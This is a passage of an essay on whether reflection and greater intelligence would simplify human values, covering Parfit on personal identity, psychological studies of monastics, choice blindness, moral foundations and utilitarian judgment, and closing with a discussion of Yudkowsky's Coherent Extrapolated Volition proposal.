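It is not obvious whether Ruth's self is more like an apple or an ancestor. In *Reasons and Persons*, the English philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that most people are wrong about what it takes for them to go on existing. They assume that any future person either is them or is somebody else, and that this is a deep fact, separate from any physical or psychological connections. Parfit denied that there is such a fact. On his view, once we know how a future person's brain, body, memories, intentions and character are connected to Ruth's, we know everything there is to know about whether she has survived. He compared persons to political parties. If a party splits in two, we can know exactly what happened without having to discover which half is really the old party.

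In one argument, Parfit imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace some of Ruth's cells and change some of her psychological features. She is obviously still there after the mildest operation, but nothing of her is left after the most drastic one. If her survival is always a deep fact, then somewhere in the range a few more cells and one small change of character must make the difference between her living and dying. Parfit found this impossible to believe. He concluded that in the middle of the range it is an empty question whether the person who wakes up is Ruth, because "Ruth has survived" and "Ruth has died" describe the same outcome.

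In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons transplant each half of Ruth's brain into a different body, and both of the people who wake up have her memories and character. Ruth cannot be both, because they are two people, and nothing could make her one rather than the other, so the best description is that she is neither. But her relation to each of them would be enough for her to survive if the other did not exist. It would therefore be strange for her to fear the operation as she fears death, and what matters must be something other than identity.

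He called it *Relation R*, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Ruth at eighty is connected to Ruth at forty if she remembers what she did then or is still carrying out plans she made then. She can be continuous with Ruth at five without remembering anything from that age, because a chain of overlapping connections joins the two.

This view weakens the case for self-interest. If no deep fact connects Ruth now to Ruth next year, it is unclear why she should worry more about a toothache she will have then than about a stranger's. Sidgwick, who could not refute egoism, had raised a similar question about David Hume's view that a person is only a series of feelings. He asked why one part of the series should care more about another part of it than about any other series.

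According to what Parfit called the *Extreme Claim*, only the deep fact could give people a reason for special concern about their own future, so they have no such reason. According to the *Moderate Claim*, Relation R gives them one. He thought both were defensible and knew of no argument that would decide between them. So even if Ruth accepts everything Parfit says about identity, she still has to decide how much to care about herself. She is in much the same position as the woman in the village, who could give up what she did for the ancestors or find another reason for it.

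Parfit wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's. His death seemed less bad once he thought of it as the fact that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones. But he did not claim that everyone would react this way. He noted that someone who still thinks the deep fact would have been worth having may conclude that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replaced by a replica.

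The arguments did not remove all of Parfit's doubts either. He compared himself to someone who looks down from the top of a skyscraper and feels afraid, although he knows he is safe. Thinking hard about the arguments could suppress his concern for his own future for a while, but he expected it to return soon, because natural selection would have favoured animals that had it.

*Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* (Wilkinson, 2023) discusses an objection by the philosopher Mark Johnston that takes the point about apples further. If identity doesn't matter because it consists in other facts, then perhaps nothing matters, because everything consists in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves. Parfit replied that the two cases differ. Because of what "survived" means, saying that Ruth has survived only redescribes the connections. The link between a person and her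 particles doesn't depend on what words mean, so a person can matter even though her particles don't. This reply protects most of Ruth's values from Parfit's argument, but some readers may wonder why a mere redescription should comfort anyone about death.

### A test with Tibetan monks and nuns

Wilkinson points out that it could be rational to care less about death even if philosophical reflection never made anyone do so. Researchers can study whether it does, and Buddhists are obvious people to ask, because their tradition teaches that there is no lasting self and that people fear death because they believe in one.

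In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared monks and nuns from Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and mostly Christian or non-religious Americans. The researchers expected the monastics to fear death least and to be the most generous with their own lives.

They first asked 520 people, including 60 monastics, how similar their personality, values and goals would be to what they were now in a week, a year and five years, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). They also asked these people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they had a core self that stays the same. A larger group, including 300 monastics, filled in a questionnaire with 31 statements about why dying in a year's time would frighten them. Four of the statements were about the destruction of the self.

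In the last task, 240 monastics, 240 Hindus and 701 Americans imagined that they had six months to live and that a medicine would give them six months more. There was only one dose, and a stranger with the same illness also needed it. Participants said whether they would keep the dose if it would extend the stranger's life by one month, two months and so on, up to more than five years.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
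|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | as above | as above | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The people who most firmly denied that they had a lasting self were by far the most afraid of losing it, and the least willing to give up six months of life for someone else. Yet 95 per cent of the monastics said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars to answer as a good Buddhist should, and the scholars' answers averaged only 2.23 for fear of self-annihilation.

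The paper's abstract is too broad when it says the monastics feared death more than any other group. On the questionnaire as a whole, they scored about the same as most of the others, and only their fear of self-annihilation stood out. The result on the medicine is also harder to interpret, because the choice was imaginary and lay Buddhists weren't asked to make it. The difference may have come from monastic training or from something else about Tibetan communities in India. Nichols and colleagues add that the monastics may have been more honest than other people, or thought they would do more good with the time than a random stranger.

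### Holding a doctrine and changing a motive

Perhaps the monastics did not really believe what they said. All 60 answered exactly 0 for five years ahead, meaning that nothing about their personality, tastes or values would stay the same. That is hard to take as a serious prediction, and they were probably reporting what their religion teaches.

But the teaching had affected more than their answers about the self. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) describes a task in which scientists give a horse all the typical features of a deer, or give a tie the features of shoelaces. Hindus and Americans were much more likely to say that the horse was still a horse than that the tie was still a tie, as if only the animal had a hidden essence. The difference was much smaller among the monastics, while lay Tibetans answered like the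 Hindus and Americans. Philosophical training seems to have changed how the monastics thought about animals without making them less afraid of annihilation.

Nichols and colleagues suggest that memory is the reason. When a monk remembers his childhood or imagines next year, it seems to him that he was there or will be there, whatever he believes about the self. The Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa similarly thought that good arguments could remove the belief in a self that people get from bad philosophy, but that only years of meditation could remove the innate sense of one. If the monastics had lost the belief that they continue after death but still felt that they continue from day to day, death would threaten the only self they felt they had. Garfield and colleagues conclude that "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all".

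One difficulty with this explanation is that the monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did. For the explanation to hold, they would have to expect a rebirth without expecting to be the one reborn, and a general question about an afterlife cannot show whether they did. Alternatively, Wilkinson suggests that monastics may think about death more often because they meditate on it, or that people who see their lives as a series of selves may feel they face many deaths instead of one. The study also compared groups at a single time instead of following people through training, so it cannot show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid.

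It does suggest that a person's motives can differ from the values she endorses. Nearly all of the monastics cited a reason not to be afraid, so they would presumably disown their fear, but they still felt it. If Ruth read Parfit and agreed with him completely, she might stop believing that her own future deserved special concern and still be just as anxious about it.

But an amplified Ruth could be very different from the monastics, who had learned a doctrine from teachers and books and had not been made more intelligent. She might be able to observe how her memory produces the sense of being one person, and perhaps weaken that sense if she wanted to. The study gives no reason to expect that she would succeed, or that she would want to after seeing what it involved.

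### Whether the core motives are feelings

The monastics' fear would be less surprising if people's most basic motives were feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent. Some people use this idea to argue that most ontological crises don't change a person's real values. On their view, the mind works out whether to feel loved from fairly simple signs, at first perhaps a parent's smile, and keeps this process largely separate from the person's other beliefs. The separation is useful because someone who could argue himself into feeling loved might not notice that his companions were planning to kill him. On this account, people use their model of the world mainly to get these feelings, so they can replace the model and still want the same feelings. The woman in the village wanted to feel safe and approved of, and she can find other ways to feel that.

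This is plausible for fear, which often doesn't depend on what people believe, but less so for love. If Ruth's children were in danger and someone offered her a pill that would make her certain they were safe, she would refuse it and go to help them. She wants the children to be safe, as de Blanc's programmers want the room to be warm, and her feeling that they are safe is only evidence of it. A theory on which she really wants the feeling reduces her values to a few simple ones before any crisis has happened.

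Feelings are not safe from ontological crises either, since pain and pleasure were one of Dai's two examples.

People who defend the idea allow an exception, because someone who observes her own mind closely enough may upset the assumptions that its parts rely on, and this can be unpleasant for a while. Self-understanding could do the same to Ruth, and Buddhists expect something like it from long meditation. None of the monastics in the study by Nichols and colleagues were long-term meditators, so it could not test whether the fear disappears after many years of meditation.

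## Studies of people who examine their values or reason well

Nobody has yet become vastly more intelligent or fully understood their own mind, so there is no direct evidence of how either would affect a person's values. But psychologists can ask people to spend a few minutes examining a value, and can compare good reasoners with weaker ones. The differences they find are mostly small, but they give some idea of what happens when people look for reasons for their values, and of whether good reasoners tend towards a single principle.

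### Asking people for their reasons

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suspected that values are beliefs nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so most people could give few reasons for theirs. In their first experiment, analysing their reasons for particular values led people to rate the importance of those values differently. In the second, analysing reasons did not change the ratings of participants who had first received supporting arguments.

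Frost (2006) explains the result in *The Use of Social Values*, a thesis that Maio supervised. In Frost's account, people care about a value such as honesty because they feel strongly about it and remember acting on it, and these feelings and memories do not depend on arguments. Adults do not tell children to be a little bit honest, so people seldom ask why honesty matters. Someone who suddenly has to say why may think of only one or two weak reasons and adjust their rating of honesty to match.

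This is fairly close to Dai's test, which requires a reason to create each value. If a few minutes of searching can shift how people rate their lifelong values, years of searching might shift Ruth's a great deal. But ratings can go up as well as down, and the second experiment suggests that the change depended on how many arguments people had available. A more intelligent Ruth could think of more arguments for her values, which might make them steadier, but also more arguments against them.

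The new ratings were not obviously better than the old ones. In the third experiment, the new ratings predicted people's related attitudes less well than the original ratings did, but only among *high self-monitors*, who adjust their behaviour to suit whoever they are with. Perhaps these people wrote down reasons that sounded good and then rated the values to match.

Similar experiments on ordinary tastes suggest that analysing reasons can make choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of about 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with about 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Students who analysed their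 reasons and students who rated every feature of every course both chose less in line with expert opinion than students who did neither.

According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a summary of the jam experiment, introspection probably made the students focus on noticeable but irrelevant features. A student might write that a jam was lumpy because lumpiness is easy to describe, and then rate it lower even though she had liked it.

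Students may have no reason to like the same jam as experts, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They let students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to give reasons first. The students who gave reasons chose humorous posters over fine art more often than the others did, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson and colleagues granted that thinking about reasons might make a preference better informed, but they assumed that people who aren't asked for reasons often choose quite well.

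Saying what is funny about a cartoon is easier than saying what is beautiful about a painting. If Ruth had to justify everything she loves in words, she might similarly keep the values that are easiest to explain, which would often be the simpler ones but not necessarily the more important ones. However, the students in these experiments had only a few minutes, and the reasons they gave may have been wrong. Ruth's self-understanding would be accurate, so she could find out that she loved a fugue for reasons she had never been able to describe.

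### Defending the opposite view

In an experiment led by Johansson, men explained why they had preferred a photograph of a stranger's face that they had not chosen. Johansson later helped to try a similar trick with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. 81 of them rated 12 general moral principles and the other 79 rated 12 statements about issues in the news, both on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

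While people filled in the second page, a slip of paper from the first page stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering statements that meant the opposite of the ones they had answered. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to. The researchers then asked people to turn back to the first page, read out some of their answers and explain them.

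Each participant read out two reversed statements, and 69 per cent accepted at least one as their own view. Three raters who did not know the original answers assessed the participants' explanations and judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. People noticed the reversal more often if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original answer was 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

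Some of them may have noticed and been too embarrassed to say so. The researchers tried to allow for this by explaining the trick afterwards, asking whether anything had felt wrong, and counting people who said yes as having noticed. Other researchers have found the same kind of blindness in consumer choices and political preferences. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* mentions these studies and says that the effect remains when researchers account for attention and engagement in the task.

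Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that the participants had no real opinions, because that would mean about half of Swedes had none on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubted that people were relying on gut feelings, since the reversed statements should then have felt wrong. This fits poorly with theories that trace moral judgments to quick emotional responses, although a sentence about email surveillance is unlikely to set off the emotional alarm that Greene describes.

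The experiment is also a problem for reflective equilibrium. Ruth is supposed to adjust her principles to fit her considered judgments, but people can evidently produce coherent arguments for judgments they have never made. People also accepted reversed versions of their general principles about as often as reversed versions of their opinions, although the politically active were more likely to notice when someone had reversed their view of a current issue. If most people's varied opinions rested on a few firm principles, we would expect those principles to be harder to reverse.

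But the study in the park didn't test attachments like a mother's love for her children. A mother would surely have noticed if someone had tried to convince her that she had just said she didn't love them. Ruth's attachments are probably much more stable than people's answers to a questionnaire about prostitution or immigration law. If so, reflection could change her explicit moral opinions a great deal without changing most of what she loves.

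### Intelligence and the moral foundations

Haidt and his colleagues developed *moral foundations theory* to explain why people disagree so much about what is wrong. In this theory, moral judgments come from several intuitive concerns, which people and cultures weight differently. A recent version of the theory's questionnaire measures six: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020) call the last three the *binding* values because they build groups and hold them together. Haidt's stories about disgusting acts that harm nobody are mainly about purity.

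The theory says that morality has several sources, so it supports the complexity thesis as an account of apparent values. Some psychologists disagree, including Kurt Gray, who argues that people condemn an act when they perceive harm in it, even if it looks harmless to someone else. If Gray is right, the foundations are different ideas about what causes harm, and the underlying concern is much simpler.

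*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) compared answers to this questionnaire with scores on tests of cognitive ability in two samples totaling 1,320 people. Some earlier studies had suggested that more intelligent people had more enlightened moral intuitions, and others that their moral intuitions were weaker. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* reports that people with higher scores endorsed all six foundations less in both samples.

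Psychologists usually measure a link like this with a correlation, and a consistent link can still be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between ability and endorsing loyalty is −0.15. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the ability test, higher than 84 per cent of people, would be expected to endorse loyalty less strongly than about 56 per cent of people do. Ability would account for just over 2 per cent of the variation (0.15²), so you would learn very little from a person's test score about how strongly she endorses loyalty.

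Even a much stronger link would not mean that intelligent people had adopted one rule. If one group rated the six foundations between 3 and 4 out of 5 on average, and another group rated each of them 0.2 lower, both groups would still value all six, in the same order. Someone who had reduced morality to preventing suffering would instead give care the highest possible rating and loyalty, authority and purity the lowest. Zakharin and Bates found that care, the foundation a utilitarian would be most likely to keep, was also weaker in more intelligent people.

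Part of the result could also come from how people use questionnaires. If less intelligent people agree a little more readily with any statement, every foundation will look stronger among them. More intelligent people may also think of exceptions. Someone who thinks of a case where loyalty didn't matter might hesitate to agree that it always does, and her rating would fall because her view had become more complicated.

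PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* points out that the data cannot show what causes what. People with weak moral intuitions may be drawn to intellectual work that rewards abstract thinking. Zakharin and Bates also relied on self-reports from a Western, English-speaking population.

### Other ways of measuring values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues have asked people in more than 60 countries to rate 56 ideals, such as honesty, success and daring, as guiding principles in their lives. As Frost explains, the ratings fall into ten types that form a circle. Neighbouring types, such as benevolence and universalism, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as tradition and stimulation, conflict. The circle has two dimensions, one running from self-interest to concern for others and the other from welcoming change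 to conserving what exists.

The two dimensions mainly describe how values relate to one another and how people's priorities differ, much as latitude and longitude give a town's exact location but little information about what is in it. Two people with the same position on both dimensions could love completely different things, so the dimensions are not the short description of human values that Yudkowsky thinks is impossible.

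According to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, some values matter more to people with higher ability, so intelligence does not seem to weaken all values. All the associations were weak, and most involved *crystallized* intelligence, roughly a person's acquired knowledge and vocabulary. *Fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was linked only to valuing security and tradition less. If amplification made someone better at solving new problems without teaching them anything, this result would give us little reason to expect most of their values to change.

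Education makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (2026) describes a study that compared parents' intelligence scores with their views on obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline. Among parents who had been to college, the more intelligent were much more likely to reject traditional norms, but the link was weaker among parents with less schooling. Perhaps college exposes people to criticism of tradition, and more intelligent students absorb more of it. In that case, intelligence helps people learn the values around them, and a very intelligent person at a traditional religious school might become more traditional than her classmates.

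*What Childhood Leaves Behind*, an analysis of 24,140 people in Britain, found that the link between people's ability and their trust in others depended on how disadvantaged they had been as children. Trust is not quite a value, but the result suggests that a person's history affects which attitudes go with greater ability.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing a value and observing what happens to the others. Maio and colleagues (2009) found that when they led people to change one set of values, compatible values became more important and opposing values became less important. If values generally behave like this, losing respect for tradition might make Ruth value novelty more. That would rearrange her values but not necessarily simplify them. It is also hard to see how all her values could disappear this way, because the decline of one strengthens its opposite.

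### Does reflection make people utilitarian?

Greene's dual-process theory predicts that people who reflect more will give more utilitarian answers to cases like the footbridge. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. People who took the test before reading moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those who took it afterwards, perhaps because the test had put them in a reflective mood.

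In a second experiment, the same researchers described a brother and sister who have consensual sex in secret without harming anyone. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one mainly when people had to wait two minutes before answering. This may be better evidence about Ruth than the dilemmas, because it suggests that reflection makes people more sensitive to how good an argument is. But it doesn't show which values have the better arguments.

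The link with utilitarian answers was weaker in later studies. Paxton, Ungar and Greene had reported a correlation of 0.39 among only 41 people. Aktas, Yilmaz and Bahçekapili found one of 0.15 among 269 people, and none among another 246. Cova and colleagues, who repeated well-known experiments in philosophy, found a correlation of 0.08 among 316 people, which could easily have been chance. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested intelligence itself in three studies and found no relation to utilitarian judgments about sacrificing one person to save others. Any link therefore seems to depend more on people's inclination to think things over than on their intelligence.

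A more basic problem with the dilemmas is that people can approve of pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others either because they care about the five or because they don't much mind killing someone. In several studies, people with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers. Patil and colleagues (2021) note that concern for consequences and aversion to harm can vary independently, so a measure that treats them as opposites can't separate the two.

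Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski worked out a way to separate them. They added versions of the dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that both a utilitarian and a deontologist would reject it. Their model supposes that a person decides by the consequences with probability *U*. If she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*, and otherwise she accepts it. This gives

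P(reject when the harm does no overall good) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject when the harm saves more people) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second line by 1 − *U* gives *D*. In the following example with invented figures, Ruth and a callous colleague answer both sets of dilemmas.

| | Rejects harm that does no overall good | Rejects harm that saves more people | *U* | *D* |
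|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Colleague | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Ruth and the colleague care about consequences equally, but he has one value fewer. A researcher who used only the ordinary dilemmas would call him far more utilitarian, because he accepts the sacrifice 90 per cent of the time and she accepts it 40 per cent of the time.

*Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019) used this method in two studies and distinguished arithmetic reflection from logical reflection. Problems like the bat and ball require arithmetic as well as second thoughts. Other tests use only words, such as asking whether "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" imply that roses are flowers. (They don't, although the conclusion is true.) People who did well on the arithmetic problems were more utilitarian, but people who did well on the logical ones were both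 more utilitarian and more deontological. A dilemma that sets five deaths against one is partly an arithmetic problem, and Byrd, in *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*, suggests from these results that utilitarian answers may be influenced more by mathematical information than by reflection as such.

The people who were best at checking an argument gave more weight to consequences and were also more committed to the rule against harm. They were further than others from having one simple principle because they held two strong ones that conflicted.

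Other experiments tested whether people must overcome their intuitions to give a utilitarian answer. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, ran four studies in which people first answered quickly while keeping something else in mind, then answered again with no time limit. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had also given that answer the first time. Weighing lives can evidently be intuitive too. Greene had suspected as much when he compared one kind of emotion to a currency.

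Reflecting can also push people the other way. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng and colleagues gave participants 48 dilemmas that varied in their costs, their benefits and the kind of moral norm at stake. Participants who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. In *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill compares Bago and De Neys's results with those of Gawronski's group. Each set of results conflicts with the evidence for the dual-process theory, and the two also seem to conflict with each other, so he finds it hard to think of any view that fits all the results at face value.

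Even if reflection did favour utilitarian answers, that would not make them correct. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it a fallacy to assume that slow, deliberate thinking is right by definition. We can check that five cents is the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem without knowing how much thought went into it, but nobody can check an answer to the footbridge case in the same way.

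### What professional philosophers believe

Philosophers spend years looking for principles and testing them against cases, which is roughly what Ruth would do after amplification. They are also somewhat more reflective than other people. Byrd's *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes data in which people who had or were working towards a doctorate in philosophy scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on a reflection test, so the average philosopher outscored about 63 per cent of the others. Byrd adds that these reflective people do not all see the connection between happiness and rightness that Sidgwick expected.

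*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which emphasises good character), about 32 per cent deontology and about 31 per cent consequentialism. These figures overlap because many chose more than one. Few seem to think that only pleasure matters. Asked whether they would enter a machine that could give them a lifetime of any experiences they liked, about 77 per cent said no and 13 per cent said yes.

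The survey is fairly good evidence that careful reflection by people of roughly our intelligence does not lead everyone to utilitarianism. It is weaker evidence about whether each person's values stay complex. If every philosopher had settled on one simple principle, but not the same one, the survey would show just as much disagreement. Dai expected something like this when he said reflection tends to make people's values diverge. The question about the experience machine is more informative, because most of those who refuse to enter it presumably value something besides their own experiences.

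Philosophers are also an unusual group. People who enjoy moral puzzles choose philosophy, and journals reward them for disagreeing with each other. We don't know what they would have believed if they had become engineers.

Training does not protect philosophers from the order and framing effects that make reflective equilibrium less reliable. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also tested framing with a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which a programme that will certainly save 200 sounds better than one under which 400 will certainly die, although the outcomes are the same. The philosophers were no less affected than the other academics, even when they had to wait before answering and consider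 different versions of the case.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), bears more directly on simplicity. Philosophers saw pairs of cases in different orders and then said which general principles they accepted. The order substantially affected which principles they endorsed. People who consider the footbridge before the switch are more likely to give both cases the same answer. If Ruth happened to consider the footbridge first, she might see no need for a principle that distinguished the two, and her theory would be shorter because of the order in which she saw the cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that such effects influence philosophers.

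A more intelligent Ruth could consider the cases in every possible order and notice where her answers changed. Ten cases have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many for a person but not for a computer. She would then know which judgments were unstable, though not which order had misled her.

### From small differences to large ones

Amplification would take Ruth far beyond anyone in these studies, so we can't reliably predict from their results how her values would change. Suppose again that the correlation between intelligence and endorsing loyalty is −0.15, and that the same linear trend continues beyond the people tested. If Ruth started at the average and gained ten standard deviations of intelligence, which would put her well above anyone who has ever lived, we would expect her to endorse loyalty 1.5 standard deviations less than the average person. About one person in 15 already endorses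 it that little, so even this huge increase in intelligence would leave her with a view that many people hold today.

But the line cannot continue forever. If the average rating is 3.5 out of 5 and the standard deviation of ratings is 0.7, then at about 24 standard deviations above average ability the line predicts a rating below 1, the lowest the questionnaire allows. The real relationship must bend somewhere, and we cannot tell from data on people of ordinary ability where it bends or in which direction.

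A relationship found across people may also be reversed when one person changes. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but anyone who speeds up will probably make more mistakes. Similarly, where intelligent people studied and whom they met there might explain why they endorse authority less. If a treatment made Ruth more intelligent overnight, her history and friends would stay the same.

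People's stated values also don't reliably predict what they will do. Frost recounts an experiment by Darley and Batson in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed someone who seemed ill. Of those who were on time, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late, and it made no difference whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan. Being in a hurry changed their behaviour far more than reasoning ability changed people's answers in the studies of moral dilemmas. An amplified Ruth might endorse the same values as before but live quite differently because she was busier or less busy.

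Growing up is the closest thing to amplification that anyone has gone through. A two-year-old becomes far more intelligent over the next 20 years and usually learns a lot about her own motives. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning at its highest level relies on general principles, so growing up may make some people's morality simpler. But the same people also come to care about justice, music, their work and the welfare of strangers, none of which mattered to them at two. Growing up involves hormones, schooling and other people as well as intelligence, so we can't infer from it what intelligence would do alone. It does show that a person can come to understand far more, reason from broader principles and still care about many more things.

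## Coherent extrapolated volition, which asks what wiser humans would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should serve humanity by acting on what people would want if they were wiser, even where that differs from what they ask for today. A parent does something roughly similar when she refuses a two-year-old a third ice cream, partly because the child would want her to if he understood more.

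Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

An AI that followed *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, would model every person's mind and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. These predictions are the "extrapolated" part. "Coherent" means the AI would act only where the predictions for different people largely agree.

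Fred also decides to kill Steve, and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI can see that his real reason is hatred. It can also see that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. So it leaves the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition. Ruth made the same kind of correction when she discounted the part of her anger that was envy.

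Yudkowsky preferred coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to giving an AI a few moral principles, because he thought any short list would leave too much out. If people have 245 separate drives and the programmers capture ten, for example, the AI will ignore the other 235. CEV also allows for human values to become simpler on reflection. If everyone who reflected would arrive at the same simple principle, which Yudkowsky thought quite unlikely, the AI would predict this and act on the principle.

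### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky used three rough measures to decide how far to trust a prediction of this kind:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.
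- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled about bananas if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI might only be able to say that he has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his wish not to kill Steve is at a medium one. Yudkowsky thought that people should not usually act on each other's extrapolated wishes beyond a short distance, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives. He was willing to let an AI go further, but thought it should do less as distance, muddle and spread increased.

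When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI would consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where it can't predict what people would decide, it should leave the options open. If everything is too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

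Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives a more everyday example. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop them from being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the former and not interfere with the latter. If it found no agreement even about being turned into paperclips, the programmers probably defined "extrapolated volition" badly.

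Yudkowsky expected a fair amount of agreement, because people who wish everyone well can all get what they want, while people who hate each other can't. But he admitted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might support a rule that let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm any of the people whose wishes counted. He would not write in a list of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would be imposing their own values on everyone else, and he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. The most he would allow was a *Last Judge*, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only say yes or no.

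Giving strong minorities more influence is also risky. Suppose representatives of different views bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, the AI picks one person at random to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a few malicious people could exploit this. If 99 per cent of people would create a future worth +1 to the others, and 1 per cent would create one worth −100, the expected value of the lottery is

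0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty future, worth 0, would be slightly better, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything for not insisting on the lottery. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and added that anyone who might miss a problem like this, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Which changes count as corrections

If Ruth took the treatment and came to care only about total happiness, she would bear most of the consequences. The stakes are higher with CEV because the AI would act on a prediction of what a wiser Ruth would want, while the actual Ruth still loves Bach. If it predicted that reflection would change nearly everyone in the same way, it could reshape the world around a single value that nobody alive yet accepted.

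The proposal therefore needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. The Arbital page imagines ancient Greeks programming an AI to bring about glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to let the AI's goals change, but not at random, and they could not have directed it towards modern values they had never heard of. The page's solution is to count a change as progress if it would result from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This list is plausible, but it assumes that these processes reliably improve values.

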